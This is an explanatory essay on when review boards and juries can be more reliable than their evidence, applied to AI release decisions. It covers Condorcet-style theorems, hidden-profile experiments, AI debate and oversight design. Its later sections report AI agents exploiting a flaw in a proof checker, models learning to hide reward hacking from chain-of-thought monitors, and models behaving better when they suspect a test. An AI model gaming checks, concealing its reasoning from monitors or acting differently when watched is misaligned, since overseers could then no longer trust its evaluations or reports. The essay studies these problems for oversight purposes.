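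Even so, the experts often beat the diverse team. They won when the sources were right 55% or 60% of the time on average, because the diverse team also consulted sources that were no better than chance, or worse. The diverse team won when the average was 70% or 75%. Whether members exchanged only their opinions or all of their evidence hardly affected which team won.

Duijf estimates that ordinary voters resemble the people in the model's less reliable settings, and concludes that small citizens' assemblies should favour expertise over diversity if only accuracy matters. The estimate is rough, and Duijf does not fit the model to data. If Duijf is right, adding someone with different sources to a release board helps only if those sources are reasonably good.

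Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, derives an exact exchange rate between the two qualities. In Karge's model, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes on their own judgement. Less copying means more diversity. Competence is the margin Δ by which voters, left to themselves, are more likely to approve the right option than a wrong one. A group that copies less by ε does at least as well as one whose margin is higher by λ if

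ε ≥ λ(1 − π) / (1 + Δ).

If Δ is 0.4 and π is 0.1, raising the margin by 10 points has the same effect as cutting copying by about 6.4 points. In that case, it may be cheaper to stop reviewers from deferring to the chair than to hire better reviewers.

However, the formula compares the minimum accuracy guaranteed for each group, and a group's actual accuracy may be far higher. With 100 voters, 20 options and a leader who is right 80% of the time, Karge's guarantee is 85%. With seven voters and two options, the formula guarantees only 33%, which is worse than a coin toss. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting how a small board will perform.

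### Experts can vote too

Even if the jury theorem applies, it does not favour ordinary people over experts. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) make this point in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, where they ask whether the values and rules that AI systems follow should be chosen by the people affected or by experts on such questions. A defender of the democratic answer might cite the theorem to argue that a large public is more likely to be right, but experts can also vote among themselves and benefit from it.

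If seven experts are each independently right 80% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. Matching them would take about 330 independent citizens who are each right 55% of the time. Even in a large country, it is hard to find 330 citizens whose errors are independent. Which group does better therefore depends on how accurate and how independent the members of each are, and neither can be learned from the theorem.

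Steingrüber and Baum's second objection is that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer. People often want values to be chosen democratically because they doubt that a correct answer exists or that anyone could identify it, so they cannot easily argue that a vote is likely to find it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies in part that a jury theorem does not need moral truths independent of all human opinion. It can use a standard that society settled on before the vote. The encyclopedia also suggests that the real problem in politics is often an ambiguous question. If some reviewers vote on whether a model will cause more than a stated amount of harm and others vote on whether its benefits justify the risk, the board has no single standard for counting errors. Designing the procedure therefore includes writing a question precise enough to avoid this problem.

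### Which idealisations matter

Some of the premises matter much less than others. For example, Condorcet's theorem covers only two options, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extension by List and Goodin to several. In their version, the option with the most votes wins, and each voter need only be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. With three options, a 40% chance of choosing the right one is enough if the chance of choosing each wrong one is 30%.

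| Premise | What happens without it | Does the conclusion depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| There are only two options (Condorcet) | Large groups still tend to be right | No |
| There are more than two options (Hong and Page) | The theorem's assumptions contradict each other | Yes |
| Members are fully independent | Larger groups can still be more reliable, but not infallible | Only for infallibility |
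| Members are equally competent | Adding weaker members can reduce accuracy | Partly |
| Easy cases are at least as common as difficult ones | Voting can make the group worse than one member | Yes |
| People recognise a better proposal | Passing proposals along can make them worse | Yes |
| Members want the same thing | The search may stop early | Yes, for Hong and Page |

The assumption that voters are equally competent matters more in small groups than in large ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group of independent voters will almost certainly be right if they are competent on average, even when many individuals are not. In a small group, weaker members can outvote an expert, but this is less of a risk if the organisers cannot tell who is best and draw all the members from the same pool.

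### Seven engineers who discuss before voting

A board that votes on whether to release a model might consist of seven security engineers who trained at similar universities and have worked at similar companies. Before voting, they all read the developer's safety report and discuss it for a day.

Hong and Page's theorem gives them no support, because they have only two options. Even if they could also propose release plans, they would tend to get stuck on the same ones because their training is similar.

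Condorcet's original theorem does not apply either. Dietrich and Spiekermann's version may, if the engineers find more cases easy than difficult. But similar people reading the same report will nearly always agree, so each is either very likely to be right about a case or very likely to be wrong. Suppose each is right 95% of the time in easy cases, which are 80% of the total, and 5% of the time in difficult ones. Each engineer is then right in 77% of all cases, and the majority in 80%. Seven fully independent reviewers who were each right 77% of the time would reach 95% by majority vote, so assuming independence would overstate this board's accuracy by 15 percentage points.

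The remaining hope is that discussion will turn difficult cases into easy ones. Discussion also makes the engineers' views more alike, but that does not undermine the newer theorem, which treats the discussion as one more common cause. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish being persuaded by a colleague's argument from copying the colleague's vote. Only copying violates their independence premise, so the board still has a reason to vote in secret.

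| Board of seven | Average member right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion (80% of cases easy) | 77% | 80% |
| Discussion makes half of the difficult cases easy (90% easy) | 86% | 90% |
| Discussion spreads bad arguments (70% easy) | 68% | 70% |

In this example, voting adds two to four points, while discussion can add or remove ten. A tenth or eleventh engineer would make almost no difference.

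*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) analyses when discussion helps. A vote without discussion can misuse a group's evidence in three ways. It gives too much weight to evidence that many members have, because that evidence affects many votes. It counts a member with weak evidence as much as one with strong evidence. And it misses conclusions that follow only from combining facts that different members know. In the paper's model, members share some of their evidence before voting and take in some of what others share.

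Discussion reliably reduced the second and third problems but sometimes made the first worse. This happened when members started with completely separate evidence, when they explained things badly but absorbed them well, or when some evidence was much easier to explain or understand than the rest. Suppose one engineer has a long statistical argument that the tests were too weak, and another points out that the model passed 98% of them. Everyone will remember the 98%, so it may sway all seven votes, while the statistical argument sways only one or two.

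The engineers have less to gain from discussion than a more varied board would, because they already know and think much the same things. Discussion will help most when one of them has noticed something easy to explain, such as that the developer tested an old version of the model. If they all share the same mistaken assumption, none of them is likely to question it, so discussion will help least in that case.

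Replacing one engineer with a fraud investigator would rarely change the verdict through her vote alone, because the other six usually agree with each other. She would have to persuade some of them, and they would have to recognise that she was right about something outside their own field.

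## Can a panel be more reliable than the evidence it is shown?

All seven engineers in the last example read the same safety report. If it is misleading, most of them will probably reach the wrong verdict, and so would most of seven hundred engineers. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, work out how reliable a panel can become when all its members rely on the same evidence. Their model is a forerunner of Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem about easy and difficult cases, and in it the difficulty comes from the evidence itself.

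### From the world to the evidence to the votes

Dietrich and List compare two kinds of jury. In one, each juror views the crime scene from a different angle and finds a separate piece of evidence. In the other, all the jurors hear the same witnesses in court, so an extra juror adds only another interpretation. Condorcet's theorem may suit the first kind, but Dietrich and List argue that most real juries and many expert panels are of the second kind. The law forbids jurors to use evidence from outside the courtroom.

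In the courtroom, causes run in a chain:

state of the world → evidence → votes

For a release board, the state of the world is whether the model is safe or dangerous. This affects the test results in the safety report, and the report affects how the reviewers vote. The model makes three assumptions:

- For any given evidence, the true state of the world makes no further difference to how people vote.
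- For any given evidence, the votes are independent of each other.
- Whatever the evidence, each voter is more likely than not to interpret it in the best possible way.

The votes are independent only given the evidence, which is a common cause in the sense of Dietrich's later paper.

Dietrich and List count as evidence everything about the case that the jurors encounter, including a defendant's smile in court and the jurors' own discussion. One juror may take the smile as a sign of innocence and another as a sign of guilt, but they are interpreting the same evidence.

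The *ideal vote* is the one a perfect interpreter of the evidence would cast. This interpreter knows how often such evidence turns up when people are guilty and when they are innocent, but not whether this defendant is guilty. The *correct vote* is the one that matches the truth. The two differ when the evidence is misleading, for example if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and the person has no alibi. Similarly, if a model passes every test in a thorough report but has a dangerous ability that appears only in a language nobody tested, the ideal vote is to release the model, but the correct vote is to block it.

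According to Dietrich and List's Theorem 4, as the panel grows, the probability that the majority casts the ideal vote approaches 1, and the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

The proof applies Condorcet's reasoning to the ideal vote instead of the correct one, so for any given evidence a large enough panel will almost certainly have a majority for the ideal vote. That majority will still be wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, because adding people removes only errors of interpretation.

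### A ceiling of 85%

Suppose the evidence is not misleading 85% of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of casting the ideal vote on any report. A reviewer can be correct in two ways:

- The report is not misleading and she interprets it well: 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595.
- The report is misleading and she misinterprets it, so the two errors cancel out: 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045.

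She is therefore right 64% of the time. A majority of nine such reviewers casts the ideal vote 90.1% of the time, by the same formula as in Condorcet's theorem. The majority is correct with probability 0.85 × 0.901 + 0.15 × 0.099, or about 78%.

More generally, let *q* be the probability that the evidence is not misleading and *M* the probability that the majority casts the ideal vote. The majority is correct with probability

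*qM* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *M*) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*M*.

When *q* is 0.85, this is 0.15 + 0.7*M*. Since *M* cannot be greater than 1, the majority cannot be right more than 85% of the time.

| Size of panel | Majority casts the ideal vote | Majority is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 78% |
| 25 | 98% | 84% |
| Extremely large | nearly 100% | nearly 85% |

The evidence also limits what an outsider can learn from the vote. Suppose half of all models are safe, and nine reviewers vote unanimously for release. If each reviewer were independent, as Condorcet assumed, and right 70% of the time, the outsider could be 99.95% sure that the model is safe. If they have all read the same report, the outsider can be only 85% sure. Dietrich and List point out that if a court requires 95% certainty to convict, shared evidence may make conviction impossible even with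 ten million unanimous jurors. A board that required 95% certainty could never release a model based on reports like these.

If the board worries more about one kind of error than the other, a smaller board can sometimes exceed the limit on one measure. Suppose the board requires very convincing evidence of safety, which exists for 40% of safe models and, misleadingly, for 1% of dangerous ones. A very large board would approve almost exactly those shares. A single reviewer who votes as that standard requires 70% of the time would approve more of the safe models, 46%, but also about 30% of the dangerous ones. A larger board applies its standard more consistently, whatever the standard is.

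### The data processing inequality

Theorem 4 covers only majority voting, but cleverer procedures, such as a long discussion or extra votes for experts, cannot exceed the ceiling either. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, under which processing evidence cannot add information about the world.

Let *X* be the state of the world, *E* the evidence and *V* whatever the procedure produces from it, such as a verdict. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *E*) is the average amount by which learning *E* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If *V* depends on *X* only through *E*, then

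*I*(*X*; *V*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *E*).

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what the evidence and the verdict together reveal about the world, depending on which one we learn first:

*I*(*X*; *E*) + *I*(*X*; *V* | *E*) = *I*(*X*; *V*) + *I*(*X*; *E* | *V*).

The term *I*(*X*; *V* | *E*) is the information the verdict adds about the state of the world for someone who already knows the evidence. It is zero because, given the evidence, the votes do not depend on the state of the world. The last term cannot be negative, so *I*(*X*; *V*) cannot be larger than *I*(*X*; *E*).

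In the example, if half of all models are safe, settling whether a particular model is safe takes one bit of information. Knowing which verdict the report supports provides 0.39 bits, the majority verdict of nine reviewers provides 0.24, and a single reviewer's vote provides 0.06.

The same limit applies to how often a procedure is right. For any report, one verdict is at least as likely to be correct as the other. A board that relies only on the report can't expect to be right more often than an interpreter who always chooses that verdict.

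This is the strongest argument for the view that only the inputs matter. It holds however competent the reviewers are and however they vote, and it applies equally to a jury, a board and an AI system that summarises reports. If the best possible interpretation of a company's reports is right 85% of the time, no change to the board's rules for discussing and voting on them will raise the board's accuracy to 90%.

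But the ceiling depends on everything the reviewers know about the particular model, which may be more than the report contains. If one of them saw the model write malicious software, she has evidence of her own, and the board can be more reliable than the report. A rule that lets the board demand more tests can also raise the ceiling. General expertise does not raise it, but brings a reviewer closer to it, because she will interpret the report better if she knows how such tests usually go wrong.

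### How close a panel comes to the ceiling

A board that is right 64% of the time is well below the 85% ceiling. The theorem also shows that a panel's procedure affects how close it comes to that ceiling. In the example, letting nine reviewers vote instead of relying on one raises accuracy from 64% to 78%, even though the report and the reviewers' abilities stay the same. A perfect interpretation of the report would raise it only to 85%.

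| | One reviewer | Majority of nine | Perfect interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 64% | 78% | 85% |
| Better evidence (not misleading 95% of the time) | 68% | 86% | 95% |
| Better reviewers (each casts the ideal vote 90% of the time) | 78% | 85% | 85% |

Better evidence helps a panel more when the panel interprets it well. Raising the evidence's reliability from 85% to 95% increases accuracy by four percentage points for a single reviewer, eight for the board of nine and ten for a perfect interpreter. This makes it hard to divide the credit for a good verdict between the panel and its evidence. If the nine reviewers are already excellent, they are so close to the limit set by their evidence that only better evidence can help much.

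How close a panel comes to the ceiling depends on how easy the evidence is to interpret. Dietrich and List suggest that a juror might cast the ideal vote 95% of the time when the evidence is easy, but only 55% of the time when it is confusing. With easy evidence, a panel can improve on a single juror by at most five percentage points. With confusing evidence, a panel of nine casts the ideal vote only 62% of the time, and getting to 95% would take about 270 jurors. No release board has 270 members, so helping each reviewer understand a confusing report may be more useful than adding votes.

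### Working out what the evidence implies

The data processing inequality concerns the information available to someone who immediately sees everything that follows from the evidence, but real people don't. Suppose reviewers read in a safety report that the model refuses 98% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and in an appendix that users can ask as often as they like. If each request has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who asks 50 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Calculating this adds no information in the technical sense, because the result follows from what the report already contains. But it could easily change a reviewer's vote, and so could a rule that someone must do the calculation before the board decides.

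Mathematics shows most clearly that people can have information without recognising what it implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when mathematicians vote on whether a conjecture is true, logic determines the correct answer, but they can still fail to recognise it. A perfect reasoner would always be right, so every mistake comes from how people process the information they have.

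In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, a panel of twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were "99%" sure it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, and finished in 2014. The referees had the whole argument, so their remaining doubt came from the difficulty of checking it.

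OpenAI had the same problem on a larger scale. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model on 372 mathematical problems, and it withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims.

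The sign error was already in the manuscripts when OpenAI published them. Whoever found it improved on the original judgement by examining the same text more carefully, without an experiment or any new fact about the world. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

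OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes another kind of check. For many of the proofs, the company also published versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Lean translates the code into a simple underlying language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects a proof if any step does not follow, so a proof that depended on a wrong sign would fail.

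According to Infobae's later article, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs without a Lean version would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Lean can also check proofs that no human could. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to digest. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

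- The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves exactly that statement.
- Several separate proof checkers accept the proof.

Several checkers guard against a bug in any one of them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists two independently written kernels that accepted the full proof. Programmers have written versions of the Lean kernel in different languages, which makes a shared bug less likely.

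But no kernel can check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. If it doesn't, every checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, just as every juror may be misled by the hair at the crime scene. Alpöge's proof avoided this problem by using a statement that experts had carefully vetted and that was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.

In the Kepler example, a computer took over from the referees. A sceptic could fairly object that Lean is a better reviewer rather than a better procedure, and that a reviewer's skill is an input. The example therefore shows that something besides the evidence matters, but it doesn't show that the rules of review do.

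Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This change in procedure would have required no new manuscripts, mathematicians or software. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew probably had no Lean version. If so, the company would have had more time to find the error before announcing them.

Reviewers of a safety report can determine by careful reasoning whether the developer's conclusions follow from its test results. But if the developer never tested for a dangerous ability, and nothing else in the report suggests the model has it, reviewers cannot discover it by rereading the report.

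## Can a procedure improve or spoil its own inputs?

A rule that lets a board order a test the developer left out is part of the procedure, but it works by changing the inputs. The test result is new evidence, so the board can be more accurate than the original evidence allowed.

What counts as an input depends on when we start looking. The safety report is an input on the day of the vote on release, but rules about what developers must test and disclose were already shaping it six months earlier. Rules also affect what reviewers are willing to say. An engineer who doubts the test results may keep quiet if the chair opens the meeting by recommending release.

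### Rules that bring in better evidence

Suppose half of all models are safe, and safety reports give the right verdict 85% of the time. Out of 200 models, the reports will favour releasing 100, of which 85 are safe and 15 dangerous. A board that follows the reports gets 85 of those 100 right. Now suppose the board orders one more test for each of the 100, and the test flags 10 of the 15 dangerous models and 5 of the 85 safe ones. If the board blocks every flagged model, it still releases 5 dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5 safe ones, so it gets 90 right, even though its reviewers are no more skilled than before.

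The board has to know what to ask for, which is easier if developers disclose what they have. Economists have studied when people will reveal bad news voluntarily. Suppose four developers have verifiable safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and the board assumes that anyone who stays silent has the average score of the silent group. If all four are silent, the board assumes 60, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The other two now average 40, so the developer with 50 publishes too, and the board can infer that the last developer scored 30. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published a version of this argument in 1981.

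The argument fails if the board can't tell whether a score exists, because a silent developer may not have run the test. Requiring developers to register every test before they run it would solve this, even if they could still choose which results to publish.

Hostile questions can also draw out evidence, as cross-examination does in court. A board could assign one member to argue against every release, but it may be better to recruit a reviewer who is already sceptical of the developer. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people told to play the dissenter stimulated a group's thinking less than someone who really disagreed.

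Reviewers can write down their own judgements before they hear anyone else's. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. They almost never made a mistake alone, but after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud, they repeated it about 37% of the time. They conformed much less when they could answer privately in writing. The task was so easy that the participants who conformed could usually see the right answer, but they didn't share it with the group.

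Paying people to find faults gives them a reason to look. If a search takes $200 worth of an engineer's time and has a 5% chance of finding a serious fault, the reward has to exceed $4,000 to make the search worthwhile. Paying only for confirmed faults discourages false alarms, but someone then has to check each report.

A channel for reporting faults helps only if someone reads the reports. Google DeepMind set 100 AI agents to work on 71 mathematical problems, with instructions not to cheat. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports that the agents solved 37 problems in the first hour, until one of them found a flaw in the system that checked the proofs. News of the flaw spread through a shared library, and "solutions" to the remaining problems appeared within 27 minutes. Of the agents, 14% exploited the flaw, 62% never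 noticed it, and 24% refused to use it. Some of those that refused tried to report it, but nobody was continuously watching the complaints channel, according to Pplware's *IA da Google aprendeu a fazer batota ao resolver problemas matemáticos*, and the agents could not remove the false solutions themselves. The complaints changed nothing, even though the evidence of cheating was available in time to stop it.

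### Laux's six principles

Overseers may lack the competence to judge an AI system or have bad incentives, such as an auditor who goes easy on a client to get hired again. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that both will happen. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for AI oversight, mainly in the public sector.

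| Principle | What it could mean in practice | Does it change the inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | An agency must explain why it uses an AI system and show by experiment that its overseers are competent | Yes, it produces evidence about the overseers and can keep out poor ones |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate | Yes, it changes who reviews |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Partly, if the members know different things |
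| Limited competence of institutions | Oversight bodies check one another, or compete | Indirectly, if competition makes them more skilled |
| Justiciability and accountability | People affected can complain, appeal or sue | Yes, for later reviews, because complaints contain new facts |
| Transparency | Outsiders can see how the oversight works | Yes, if outsiders then point out faults |

The last column applies this distinction to Laux's list, and some of the entries are debatable. Laux stresses that the principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them less dependent on one client, but a new auditor has less experience with the system, so the same rule can improve one input and harm another.

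Laux thinks the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match almost always involves too few people to gain accuracy by combining their judgements. If the rule is meant to increase competence, he thinks it should require a third person. With the 10% error rates of the earlier example, a majority of three would reject only 2.8% of true matches, down from 19% with two checkers, but it would also confirm 2.8% of false ones, up from 1%. The three-person rule may still be worse if accusing an innocent person matters much more than missing a match.

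### Facts that only one member knows

Even when a group has all the evidence it needs, its members may not share it. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) demonstrated this with groups of four students who chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good traits and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The remaining traits were neutral.

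In some groups, every member read everything. Before the discussion, 67% of these students preferred A, and afterwards 83% of the groups chose it. In other groups, Stasser and Titus divided the information so that B looked better to everyone. Each student read all four of A's bad traits but only two of its eight good ones, and all four of B's good traits but only one of its bad ones. Together, the four students in a group still had the complete list. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can see which choice is best only by combining what they know. Only 25% of these students preferred A before the discussion, and afterwards 24% of the groups chose it.

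Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, a fact that *n* people know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 30%, a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. On a board of nine, the figures are 96% and 30%. Adding members makes shared facts more likely to come up but doesn't change the chance for a fact that only one person knows.

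Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989) tested this in *Information Sampling in Structured and Unstructured Discussions of Three- and Six-Person Groups*. On average, the groups discussed 46% of the facts that everyone had and 18% of those that only one member had, and the gap was wider in the larger groups. Half of the groups were told to review all the relevant information and not to state their preferences at the start. They discussed more facts, but mostly ones that everyone already knew, so the instruction didn't fix the imbalance.

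The pattern has held up well. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information. Groups that brought up more of their unshared facts made better decisions. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) covered teams more broadly, across 72 studies, and found that performance was more closely related to sharing unique information than to how openly a team talked in general.

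These experiments don't show how often real boards fail in this way. The researchers arranged the facts so that the shared ones were misleading, and most boards will have many cases in which the shared facts support the right decision. But the risk is greatest for boards whose members have different knowledge, which are the boards that epistemic democrats recommend.

The experiments also complicate the advice to record judgements before discussion. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed. A board could collect its members' first votes but keep them sealed, and begin the discussion by asking each member for facts the others may not have.

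### Debate between AI systems

A human judge may have to decide a question that an AI system understands much better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose having two AI systems argue for different answers, taking turns to respond to each other, before the judge decides who won. Training rewards each system only for winning. The researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that the best strategy is to tell the truth.

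Suppose a judge must decide whether a 400-page test log contains any sign that a model can write malicious software. One system answers no, and the other answers yes and points to page 212. The judge then has to read only that page. If it turns out to be harmless, the first system can explain why.

This argument has a mathematical version. A judge with limited time who sees only one side's case can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes NP and is probably much larger. Each debater has an incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point, so the judge doesn't need to examine every possible line of argument.

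Irving and colleagues tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple AI classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two debaters took turns revealing pixels to support rival answers.

Later experiments used written arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024) asked questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues (2023) used human debaters on a similar task and compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

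| Experiment | Judge | Comparison | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier | Six random pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI model | No story and no arguments | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | No story and no arguments | 60% | 88% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | One adviser | 74% | 84% |

Most of these gains include the benefit of new evidence. Khan's judges started with only the question, and the debaters gave them passages from the story. Comparing debate with a single adviser is a better test of the debate rules, because an adviser can quote the story too. The gain in that comparison was ten points.

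In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on several kinds of task, varying the judge's disadvantage. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information. So debate seems to help most reliably by getting evidence to the judge.

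A debater can also defeat an honest opponent by making an argument too complicated to check. It might present a thousand steps, one of them wrong, so that the opponent knows there is a mistake but cannot find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy in which one system breaks its claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that small errors in the estimates do not change the final answer too much.

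A large gap in ability between overseer and system remains a problem. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) estimates how often a weaker AI overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger. (In chess, a player with that advantage would expect to take about 91% of the points.) The estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate and between 9% and 14% in three other games, which included spotting malicious code. Even debate offers little protection at this gap, since the overseer would fail nearly half the time.

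### Penalties that teach a model to hide

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can reveal reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) notes that models often state plans to do this openly, with phrases like "Let's hack".

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, as penalising it for writing something like that would. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

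If those signs are a good measure of the hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. A reviewer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure was probably the cause. It was a small run, however, and not part of any model that Google released.

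OpenAI had found much the same in 2025. Penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent, so the company advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought. Google now avoids training directly against its monitors, according to a passage from the safety report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Training can also improve this evidence. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues gave models questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. They first taught some models to admit when a hint had influenced them, then trained all the models in a setting that rewarded following the hints. Undetected hacks made up 6% of responses from the models taught to admit the influence and 88% of responses from the others. The first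 stage of training was meant to make the hacks visible, and someone still has to act on what the models admit.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results are also less useful if a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

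In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The article also mentions OpenAI's finding that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching.

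A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour, so the 96% does not show that the results were wrong. There is some evidence of an effect in a related model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and tested one added sentence in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

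Anthropic has looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, they linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

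A test that the model recognises as a test may mislead a release board, and repeating it won't fix that. If Fable 5.2 behaved in real use as it did without the added line, a board that saw only the 7% figure would underestimate its cheating almost fivefold. The board could instead ask for tests with fewer clues, or for logs of ordinary use. Outside reviewers sometimes see material that the public does not, as the evaluator METR did with some of Anthropic's examples.

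### Who gets the credit?

The board that could order extra tests was right about 90 models out of 100, instead of 85. Someone who thinks only the inputs matter could point out that all five extra correct verdicts came from better evidence, and that any other board with the same test results would have done just as well. Someone who defends the procedure could reply that nobody would have run those tests without the rule.

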